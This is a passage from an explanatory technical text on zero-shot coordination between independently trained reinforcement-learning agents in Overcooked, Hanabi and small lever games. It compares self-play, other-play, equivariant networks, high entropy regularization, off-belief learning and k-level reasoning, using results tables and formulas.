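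Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. The methods were ordinary self-play; self-play with varied starts; other-play, which discourages arbitrary choices; and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a range of self-play partners at different stages of their training. Each cell in the table gives the agents' average score when paired with a copy of themselves, followed by their average with agents from other runs.

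| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
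| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

In Test-Time Simple, varied starts improved the self-play score from 145 to 161, but the average with agents from other runs rose only from −81 to −55. A cook who ignored all signals and alternated between the two possible recipes would average zero, so these pairs would have done better without trying to communicate. Recordings of the games show that they scored badly because when a self-play agent used its private signal, a partner from another run would stall or keep delivering the wrong dish.

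Varied starts helped much more in Demo Cook Simple, where the average with other runs rose from 36 to 112. An onion in the pot is direct evidence that the recipe contains onions, so the second cook needs no private code to interpret it. As in the button-and-bulb game, broader experience can help an agent respond to information already available, but cannot teach it what an arbitrary signal means.

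None of these four methods came close to solving the layouts. Chirra and colleagues have since used language models to write policies as computer code, and these policies outperformed the four methods with unfamiliar partners on all six layouts.

### Self-play in a vast number of kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also proposed testing the rival explanation by training a single agent to work in arbitrary layouts. Habits that suit only one kitchen would then be useless, so self-play might have to produce more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use.

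In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment. Their program took the walls of one of the five original kitchens and placed the pots, onions, dishes, serving areas and cooks at random, which could produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion timesteps, always with a copy of itself. It never saw the original arrangements, but the original kitchens were not entirely new to it because it had trained within the same walls.

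A smaller game shows why this could help. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" works as well as the reverse. Agents that trained only on this version settled on one assignment and did badly with partners from other training runs.

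Jha and colleagues then trained agents with the squares and starting positions placed at random. A rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares can be anywhere, so an agent has to account for where its partner is going. These agents had not seen the fixed version in training, but they scored 0.931 on it with partners from other runs, compared with the 0.955 that a player responding perfectly to its partner would have scored.

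The approach also worked in Overcooked. Averaged over the five original layouts, the cross-environment agents scored higher with partners from other training runs than agents specialised in each layout did. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the specialised agents that had trained with varied or partly random partners scored zero.

Kang and colleagues later retested the method in four of the original layouts. Each cell again shows the average for an agent paired with a copy of itself, followed by the average for an agent paired with agents from other runs.

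| Layout | Self-play in one kitchen | Self-play across kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 |

Cross-environment agents scored higher with strangers in every layout, but lower with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, the gap between the two scores shrank from 126 points to 30, mostly because the self-play score fell; the score with strangers rose by only 20 points. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that an agent is a good partner.

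Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, who played 200-timestep games with each type of agent. The cross-environment agents outscored fictitious co-play agents and self-play agents trained in the kitchen being played, but not agents trained with E3T, a method that makes the training partner act randomly some of the time. People still rated the cross-environment agents best overall and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents readily got out of people's way, which may have lowered their scores somewhat.

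So self-play can produce a reasonable partner for people without any human data, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested it might. The study did not include an agent trained with a model of human play, so we cannot tell from it whether varied experience would provide all of the advantage that human data gave in the original experiment. It also does not show that the agents learned human conventions, because they may simply have become better at avoiding collisions and carrying on after something unexpected.

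### Where conventions still matter

Conventions still cause some of the failures in Overcooked and similar games. Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares to the green-square game and let the agents earn the reward on either colour, which raised the number of equally good ways to coordinate from two to four. The cross-environment agents' score with new partners fell from 0.931 to 0.404, although they still did better than agents trained on the fixed version.

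Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents did well when the goals were in new places but the partner was familiar. When the partner was new too, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training in many environments does not stop self-play agents from forming conventions.

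Cross-environment agents also had different habits in Overcooked. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some tended to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. Yet in tests by Kang and colleagues, cross-environment agents lost only 28 points on this layout when they played with unfamiliar partners, while ordinary self-play agents lost 246. Agents with different habits can still work well together if each can cope with the other's choice.

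Jha and colleagues describe two self-play agents that had learned incompatible conventions in Counter Circuit. One went clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work, and the other went counterclockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. The two struggled together, but a single cross-environment agent could work with either by being flexible about direction rather than picking the right one.

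The same seems true with people in Coordination Ring, who have no fixed direction of travel. An agent there needs to adapt to the person's direction, as the best-response agent did when it was carrying onions.

A newer study also leaves the role of conventions unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked 73 people to play either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with six types of agent. Agents trained with both varied kitchens and varied partners scored higher than those trained only in varied kitchens. But some of the training partners were only partly trained, so they differed in skill as well as in habits. The agents' internal activity tracked a partner's general skill rather than what that partner intended to do next. The agents may have done better with people largely because they had learned to work with less skilled partners.

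The OvercookedV2 layouts are a stronger test of conventions, because a cook who cannot see the recipe has to learn it from the other cook. Gessler and colleagues provided an interface for people to play these layouts, but their own experiments paired programs only with other programs.

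## Other-play: avoiding arbitrary choices a stranger cannot guess

In the OvercookedV2 kitchens, agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate largely because each had learned private signals. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes self-play training so that many such signals no longer help. It needs no data about people and relies on the idea that strangers can work out some choices from the rules of a game but cannot guess arbitrary ones.

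### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with the lever game, in which two strangers score only if they choose the same lever out of ten. In the simplest version, every lever pays 1 point. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players can only guess. They match with probability 1/10 and average 0.1 points.

In the version described earlier, one lever pays 0.9. Players who guess among the other nine match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11 points, while players who both pull the 0.9 lever score 0.9. Making one lever slightly worse raises what two strangers can expect to earn from 0.1 to 0.9, because both can pick out that lever.

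The odd lever is a good choice even if the partner probably won't pull it. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks at random from the other nine. Pulling the odd lever then earns 0.9q on average, and pulling one of the others earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is better when q is greater than about 11%.

In self-play, players can settle on the same 1-point lever and score 1 every time, so a pair that pulls the odd lever can always improve by switching. Successful self-play therefore never selects the odd lever, even though it is the best choice for strangers. Hu and colleagues ran both methods with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

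### Symmetries and the two objectives

A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves the game unchanged. Swapping the names of two 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the odd lever isn't, because it changes the payoffs. Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. If we mirror the room from left to right and swap the commands "left" and "right", the robot faces the same problem.

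Formally, a symmetry φ replaces each state s, action a and observation o with another one, so that

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The rewards and the players' observations must match in the same way. The lever game has 9! = 362,880 symmetries, one for each way of reordering the nine equal levers. Hanabi has at least 5! = 120, because its rules treat the five colours alike.

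A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π uses a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card", the relabelled policy φ(π) might use a blue hint for that. Each policy works equally well with a copy of itself, but the two misread each other. The two training objectives are:

Self-play: π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

Other-play: π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

Here E is the average over all the game's symmetries, each equally likely. Self-play assumes that the partner's policy fits the agent's own exactly, whereas other-play assumes only that the partner has some relabelled version of that matching policy.

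In the lever game, suppose both players' policy is to pull lever 3. Other-play randomly relabels the nine equal levers, so the partner is equally likely to pull any of them, and the policy's expected score is only 1/9. No symmetry swaps the odd lever with another, so pulling it still scores 0.9 and is the best policy under other-play.

Other-play is a small change to training that researchers can add to any self-play algorithm. At the start of each game, the program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent. In Hanabi, one agent may see the red cards as green while its partner sees them as blue. If the first agent tries to use "green" as a code for discarding the oldest card, the colour name its partner receives changes from game to game, so the partner cannot learn the code. Ordinary colour hints still work because the relabelling applies to both the cards and the stacks, so the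 partner can tell which cards the hint points out and which stack they belong to.

### Why both designers should adopt it

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best method for two designers to agree on if they have no common labels for the game's actions and observations. Relabelling both players' policies in the same way does not change their score, so J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)). Since only the difference between the players' labels matters, relabelling one player at random has the same effect on the average score as relabelling each player independently.

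The two designers have no common labels, so a method that can produce a policy is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of it. If both designers use that method, their average score is therefore the policy's other-play score. Other-play chooses the policy with the highest such score, so no other method that both designers could adopt would do better.

If two designers both use other-play, neither can gain by being the only one to switch to another method. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium because the designers are choosing learning methods instead of individual moves.

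The argument for other-play covers partners whose designers also use it, so experiments have to test whether other-play helps with people. The argument also assumes that only one policy, apart from relabelled versions of it, has the highest other-play score. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that this is not always true.

### Results in Hanabi

Before other-play, Bard and colleagues had found that some independently trained Hanabi agents scored almost nothing together in two-player games. The same happened in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another. They also paired their agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that keeps track of what each player should know. SmartBot crashed because the learned agents made moves it assumed nobody would make. After simple fixes, the teams scored zero.

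Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best-performing learning method for Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with each version, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. Every pairing played 10,000 games. Two of the versions included the card-prediction task described earlier.

| Training method | With a copy of itself | With the other agents | With the other agents, worst agent removed |
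|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the average score with other agents by almost 13 points and had almost no effect on self-play. The prediction task alone helped even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that they address partly different problems.

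Among agents trained with other-play, those with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies and did worse together.

One ordinary SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play removed such colour codes. The other-play agent that Hu and colleagues examined used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a card was before giving a rank hint. Experienced players do not usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

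They had also tried two approaches that do not use symmetry. In k-level reasoning, each new agent learns a best response to the previous one, starting from an agent that plays at random. Across ten levels, the highest average score between separately trained agents was 6.87. In a cognitive hierarchy, each agent learns to play with all the earlier agents in the sequence, and the highest average score was 2.48. Both approaches were also slow to train.

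### The test with people

Hu and colleagues' test with board-game players, described earlier, also included an other-play program. The 20 participants knew Hanabi but were not experts, and each played one game with each program. Two people played each deck, one with each program, so that an easy or difficult deck would not favour either program. The researchers also alternated which program people played with first.

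People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play program and 85% with the self-play program. The other-play program scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = .004).

The published rules score a lost game as zero. Under those rules, the other-play program would have scored points in only 11 games and averaged at most 13.75, compared with at most 3.75 for the self-play program. Other-play therefore produced a better but still unreliable partner. Its average was close to the roughly 15 points that an earlier hand-written program, designed to play well with people, scored in a separate study.

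The test compared only one program of each kind. The other-play program was the best of the 12 agents that had also trained on the prediction task, and the self-play program was one that Hu and colleagues downloaded. The two may have differed in other ways, so we cannot be sure how much of the advantage came from other-play.

With other agents, the self-play program had averaged 20.99 across seeds, and the other-play program came from a group that averaged 22.07 across seeds and network designs. These averages are only about one point apart, but the programs' scores with people differed by 6.6 points.

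Agents can agree with each other for reasons that do not apply to people. Bard and colleagues trained several agents with a method called Rainbow, and the agents learned nearly identical strategies. They mostly gave rank hints, typically to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the agents converged because they could remember only the last action and began with similar estimates of how good each move was.

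Hu and colleagues observed something similar when they trained two separate groups of four agents, with the agents in each group practising together. Agents averaged about 23.5 within their own group and 20 with the other group. They did well across groups only because they seldom gave colour hints, which the two groups used very differently. Hu and colleagues still found the agents hard to play with.

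### Arbitrary choices that survive

Relabelling colours prevents agents from giving each colour its own secret meaning, but they can still give all colours the same one. The other-play agent that did worst when paired with the best one used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling does not disrupt it, and a new partner has no way of guessing it.

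Other-play also requires designers to know the symmetries in advance. In Hanabi, they can identify the colour symmetry from the rules. Treutlein and colleagues point out that, in general, finding a game's symmetries is equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels.

A more basic problem is that several incompatible policies can all be best under other-play. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-round game with two identical levers. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

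The players can only guess in the first round, so they average zero points. If they fail to match, they have to guess again. If they match, they have a shared precedent, so they can both repeat the lever they just pulled or both switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a point in the second round. Since the players match in the first round half the time, both rules average 0.5 points over the game.

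But if one player repeats and the other switches, they are certain to fail in the second round whenever they match in the first, so they average −0.5. Relabelling the levers does not help, because "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing whatever the levers are called. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 other-play agents on this game, and the agents learned the two rules about equally often. The problem disappears with ten levers, because repeating still identifies a single lever, while switching leaves nine to choose from.

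This breaks the proof that other-play is the best method to agree on, because two designers who both use it may end up with incompatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why SAD agents with other-play scored over 8 points lower with each other than with themselves in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues also proposed that each designer train several other-play agents and choose one using a shared tie-breaking rule. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random settings assigned each agent a number, and the designer kept the agent with the highest number. They proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal when designers share a method but no labels. In two small games, this approach also brought the game scores of separately trained agents playing together close to the theoretical maximum.

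However, the designers now have to agree on the tie-breaking rule, which may itself be an arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues therefore concluded that the formal problem was wrong and proposed the stricter version of zero-shot coordination described earlier. A preference for simple policies might be an acceptable tie-breaking rule, since it would favour "repeat" without any special agreement.

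Sometimes no tie-breaking rule gives a sensible answer. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the final round, so the players can be told apart. The best policies under other-play use this difference to decide which player should change levers after a failed match. Treutlein and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary and would prefer both players to guess again, but other-play will not learn to do this because guessing scores less.

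The benefit of other-play in Hanabi also depends on how researchers train the agents. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* reports that adding other-play lowered the average score when separately trained agents played together, for all three learning methods tested. With SAD, the average fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The other two declines were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. These agents differed only in random seed, whereas Hu and colleagues also varied the network design, which may help explain why plain SAD did so much better here than in their experiment. All the agents trained for the same length of time, which may have disadvantaged other-play if its harder task takes longer to learn.

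The same study measured how often a new partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner. This rate correlated strongly with the score the agent and new partner achieved together (coefficients between about 0.87 and 0.91). Other-play makes agents' training partners more varied, but a new partner can still behave very differently from all of them.

### Does it survive different code?

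The stricter version of zero-shot coordination rules out shared code, so other-play should still work when different teams write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues tested this by varying implementation details such as the type and depth of the network, its starting weights and how the learning rate changed during training. They found almost the same average scores within versions (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and across versions (4.75 to 4.94).

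Wolski and colleagues discarded versions that scored below 5 even with copies of themselves. Leaving them out avoids mistaking weak play for incompatibility, but real designers may also produce weak agents. All the versions also used the same basic learning algorithm. The result therefore supports the claim that different programmers can use other-play successfully together, but it does not show whether other-play works with partners who use a different method.

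### Building symmetry into the network

Other-play teaches an agent about symmetry through examples, and the agent may not learn it completely. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) design the network so that its policy is guaranteed to respect symmetry. A policy is equivariant if relabelling the situation relabels the action in the same way. For example, if an agent hints red in one situation, it must hint blue when red and blue are swapped.

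Muglich and colleagues run a network on several relabelled versions of the same situation, translate each answer back into the original labels and average the results:

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ ψ(g x).

Here ψ is the original network, x is the situation and G is a set of relabellings. The sum runs over every relabelling g in G, and g⁻¹ translates the answer back. The averaged network is equivariant for these relabellings provided that G is a group, which means, among other things, that applying one relabelling after another gives another relabelling in G. Designers can apply this averaging to an existing agent without further training.

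Using all 120 colour relabellings would have taken a lot of compute, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of five and ten. The table shows the effect of the group of ten on existing Hanabi agents. The first two rows show the agents from Hu and colleagues, and the third shows a set trained with independent Q-learning, an older method in which each agent learns separately.

| Agents | Average with other agents, before | After | Games lost, before | After |
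|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |

The other-play agents changed, which fully equivariant agents would not have done, so their training had not removed all the colour conventions. But the gain of 1.16 points closed only a small part of the gap of more than 8 points to their self-play score. The remaining 110 relabellings might have increased the gain, though much of the gap probably came from choices that colour symmetry does not cover.

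Agents trained with other-play on the same ten relabellings, and then averaged in this way, scored 16.08 with each other. This is also higher than the original 15.32, but the two scores come from different sets of agents.

Muglich and colleagues note that an equivariant agent is not necessarily competent. For example, an agent that chooses every action at random respects every symmetry. Averaging can also push an agent towards random play if it behaved very differently under different labels, which may be why the ordinary SAD agents improved so little.

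### Keeping partners unpredictable in training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a way to avoid many arbitrary conventions without listing any symmetries. A Dec-POMDP is a formal model of games such as Hanabi, in which players share a reward but may see different things. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training methods include a small entropy bonus to keep agents exploring, and Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger.

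One of their examples shows why this can work. Two players each choose X, Y or Z. They score 2 if both choose X or both choose Y, and −2 if one chooses X and the other Y. If either chooses Z, they score 1. Self-play settles on X or Y, so paired agents from separate runs score 2 or −2 equally often and average zero. With a large entropy bonus, each agent trains with a partner that chooses almost at random. Choosing X or Y then earns an average of (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, while Z always earns 1, so both agents learn to prefer Z.

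The agents still act somewhat randomly at the end of training, which would lower their scores. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each agent always take its most probable action, a step called greedification.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the entropy bonus above which training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that the agent stores separate probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact direction of improvement. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy steps used in real training, but they found an error in that part of the proof and now present the result as a conjecture.

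The method worked very well in Hanabi, even with neural networks and a standard self-play algorithm. The table gives an agent's average score with copies of itself, then with agents from other seeds. Each setting had four seeds, or five in the five-player game.

| Players | Small entropy bonus | Large entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
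| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

The two-player average of 24.45 with other seeds beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised method. A different network design raised the five-player average with other seeds from 21.27 to 23.59. The bonus was five times its small setting in games with up to four players and eight times in five-player games. Some failures that researchers had attributed to self-play in general therefore depended on a single training setting.

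A strong entropy bonus can stop an agent from learning to rely on its partner, because the partner acts almost at random during training. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can also end the game for 1 point. When showing Bob the animal deducts 3 points, agents learn to show it and score 7. When it deducts 8, showing the animal would still score 2 with a reliable Bob, but Bob guesses too unreliably during training, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point.

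The lever game causes the same difficulty. With a partner that pulls levers almost at random, each 1-point lever earns about 0.1 on average, and the odd lever earns 0.09. Above the entropy threshold, agents therefore prefer the nine equal levers to the odd one but have no reason to favour any one of them. After greedification, two strangers again match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.9 under other-play.

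In Yokai, the game that Wolski and colleagues used, agents scored the same with familiar and unfamiliar partners only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play effectively. In Overcooked, by contrast, scores with unfamiliar partners sometimes kept improving as the bonus rose to 0.50, at least five times the highest value that Forkel and colleagues had seen in earlier studies of the game. They did not test any of these agents with people.

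## Off-belief learning: reading a move only for what it shows

Other-play removes many arbitrary conventions, but not the one in which every colour hint means "play your fifth card". Off-belief learning goes further by stopping an agent from reading any meaning into its partner's choice of move. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent can act optimally, and expect its partner to do the same, without assuming any shared conventions.

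### Grounded play

Suppose a Hanabi player learns from a hint that one of her cards is green. The rules require hints to be true, so she can rely on this whatever her partner's habits are. If the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, she can also infer that she should play it. Grounded play uses the fact that the card is green and ignores the agreement.

A grounded player can still communicate by telling a partner both the colour and the rank of a useful card, which helps any partner who acts sensibly on what they know. But this takes two hints, where players with a convention might need only one.

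Conventions can also build on each other. Once two players agree that a certain hint means "play this card", not playing the card can signal that something else is more urgent. Self-play agents can develop many such layers, and each agent relies on its partner to follow them all.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues introduced the original version of the cat-and-dog game mentioned earlier. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely. She can signal with the light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or end the game and gain 0.5.

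If the two have agreed what the light means, they score 10 every time. If Bob has to guess its meaning at random, he is right half the time, and they average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5. Strangers should therefore remove the wall, which partners with an agreement have no reason to do.

Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three methods and paired them. The self-play agents all used the light, and scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. The off-belief agents removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

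The third method was the cognitive hierarchy, whose first trained agent learns to play with a random partner. A Bob who chooses at random among his three options averages (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17, even when he can see the animal. The first Alice in the hierarchy therefore stops and takes 1 point. Later agents adopted arbitrary light signals and never discovered the move involving the wall.

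Other-play would also favour the wall, but only if the designer specified in advance that cats and dogs are interchangeable. Off-belief learning does not need this information.

### How the method works

An agent choosing a move has to consider what its partner's past moves reveal about the hidden part of the game, and what its partner will do next. Self-play answers both questions with the same policy. Off-belief learning separates them:

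1. Choose a base policy π₀, usually one that picks legal moves at random.
2. On each turn, estimate the hidden situation as if π₀ had made every past move.
3. Choose the move that works best on that estimate if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from now on.
4. To train the next level, use π₁ as the base policy and repeat.

In symbols, the value of a move a to a player who has seen the history h is

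Q(h, a) = Σ B₀(s | h) [R(s, a) + V₁(s′)].

The sum runs over every situation s that fits what the player has seen. B₀(s | h) is the probability of s if π₀ made all the past moves, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(s′) is the average reward still to come if everyone follows π₁ from the resulting situation s′. The new policy is

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(h, b)/T),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all legal moves b. The temperature T is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more reliably the agent picks the best move, while equally good moves always get equal probability.

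In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob sees the light on. An Alice who moves at random would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing is worth 0 on average, so he stops for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he guesses correctly. Alice plans for this Bob, so the light is worth 0.5 to her, stopping is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5.

Bob wrongly assumes that Alice's past moves were random. But Alice correctly expects him to assume this, and both correctly expect sensible play from now on. These correct expectations are an advantage over training with a large entropy bonus when showing the animal loses 8 points. An off-belief Alice assumes that Bob will guess correctly once he sees the animal, so she would show it and score 2 rather than stop and score 1.

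### Why separate runs reach the same policy

Self-play runs can settle on different conventions because each agent learns what a signal means while its partner is still learning when to send it. Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation of past moves before training starts. The value of the last move in a game then depends only on B₀ and the rewards, which never change, so π₁ has only one possible form at that point. The value of each earlier move depends on B₀, the rewards and the later moves, which are already settled, so working backwards determines the whole policy. Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of a base policy and a temperature above zero leads to exactly one new policy. In theory, two designers who agree on both will produce compatible agents without sharing code.

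Any base policy that ignores private information leads to the same grounded beliefs as the random one, because its moves reveal nothing about what the player can see. Hu and colleagues chose random moves because they produce varied situations to train on.

The proof applies only to games of limited length in which players take turns. If two players move at the same time and score only by matching, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on any match. Designers can avoid this by having the players move one after the other and hiding the first move from the second player, but the order they choose may affect the result.

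Even then, the method can miss the best choice for strangers. In the lever game, the second player treats the hidden first pull as random, so both players prefer the nine 1-point levers to the odd one. They can then only guess among the nine, as they do after training with a large entropy bonus. Adding levels does not help, because each level starts from a base policy that avoids the odd lever.

### Results in Hanabi

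Hanabi has too many possible situations to calculate B₀ exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a player's own cards as if π₀ had made all the past moves. Whenever the agent chose a move in training, the program drew a possible hand from this network and simulated the agent's move and its partner's reply with that hand. The agent then learned from the simulated result. Giving self-play agents the grounded probabilities as extra information would not have been enough, because they could still have developed their own conventions.

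The table shows average two-player scores over five training runs of each method, with lost games counted as zero. Clone Bot is a human proxy that Hu and colleagues trained on about 241,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. It averages 21.01 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Method | With a copy of itself | With other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
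| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points out of 25 in Hanabi, which indicates how far a team can get without conventions. When these agents played a card, they knew both its colour and its rank more than 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases they knew only the rank, but the card was usually safe to play whatever its colour. They gave so many hints that they often ran short of hint tokens. Late in the game they would then risk a life or two by playing cards they knew nothing about, and stop when they had one life left.

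Compared with other-play, level 4 scored about the same in self-play, 2 points higher with other runs and almost twice as high with Clone Bot. Most of the improvement with Clone Bot after level 1 came at level 2. In three-player games, level 2 had the highest score with Clone Bot (14.09), although scores with other runs kept rising at levels 3 and 4.

Dizdarević and colleagues later tested a level-4 agent with human proxies they had built from about 101,000 two-player games by people using H-group conventions. The agent, trained without human data, averaged 21.04 over 1,000 games, while an other-play agent averaged 13.91. The best agent trained on the 1,858 two-player human games that the researchers released averaged 19.41. The proxies averaged 22.76 when playing with each other.

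### How conventions return at higher levels

A level-2 agent interprets its partner's moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Level-1 agents choose hints for a reason, so a level-2 agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent can also infer that the partner probably sees something wrong with it.

Hu and colleagues traced the conventions of higher-level agents to the order in which level-1 agents give hints. To get a card played, a level-1 agent names the card's colour or rank first, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card they know they can play. Naming the colour first therefore gives the partner information about the situation beyond the colour itself. Level-2 agents use this extra information, and agents at the next levels strengthen and refine the resulting conventions. By level 4, the agents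 used colour and rank about equally when deciding what to play, as Clone Bot did.

Each level has only one possible result given the level below, so separate runs should add the same conventions in the same order, unlike in self-play, where conventions are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues also prove that each level scores at least as well in self-play as its base policy, apart from a small loss that disappears as T approaches zero.

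In practice, training errors accumulate. The gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi grew from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. In Cat and Dog, higher-level agents from different runs began to disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that occur too rarely in training. The light is probably one example, since a level-1 Alice hardly ever uses it.

### K-level reasoning with all levels trained at once

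K-level reasoning also starts from a random player, but each agent assumes that its partner will keep playing one level below it, whereas an off-belief agent assumes that its partner will play well from now on. The difference matters most at the first level, where a k-level agent has little reason to give hints because its random partner would ignore them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022), these level-1 agents averaged about 4 points with copies of themselves, compared with almost 21 for level-1 off-belief agents.

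The k-level agents in the other-play study were trained one level at a time and did badly with agents from other runs. Cui and colleagues repeated this with five levels, then trained all five at the same time, regularly giving each agent an updated copy of the agent below it. In a third version, they also trained a best response to all the levels together, with the most weight on the top two.

| Method | With a copy of itself | With other runs | With Clone Bot |
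|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| All levels plus a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

Cui and colleagues trained their own Clone Bot, so the off-belief score with it differs from the one in the previous table. The best-response version beat off-belief learning by about 0.6 points with this proxy, but scored slightly lower when paired with other runs. The best-response version doesn't need a simulator that can start from an invented situation.

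Training one level at a time failed because each agent learned the quirks of a single, unchanging partner. Level-5 agents scored an average of 22.77 with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with the familiar partner and in about 20% with unfamiliar ones, though this second rate varied widely. In more than 90% of these losses, the agent estimated a gain from the fatal play and a loss from safe alternatives. Cui and colleagues take such nonsensical estimates as a sign that the agent was in an unfamiliar situation, much like the self-play agents in Overcooked.

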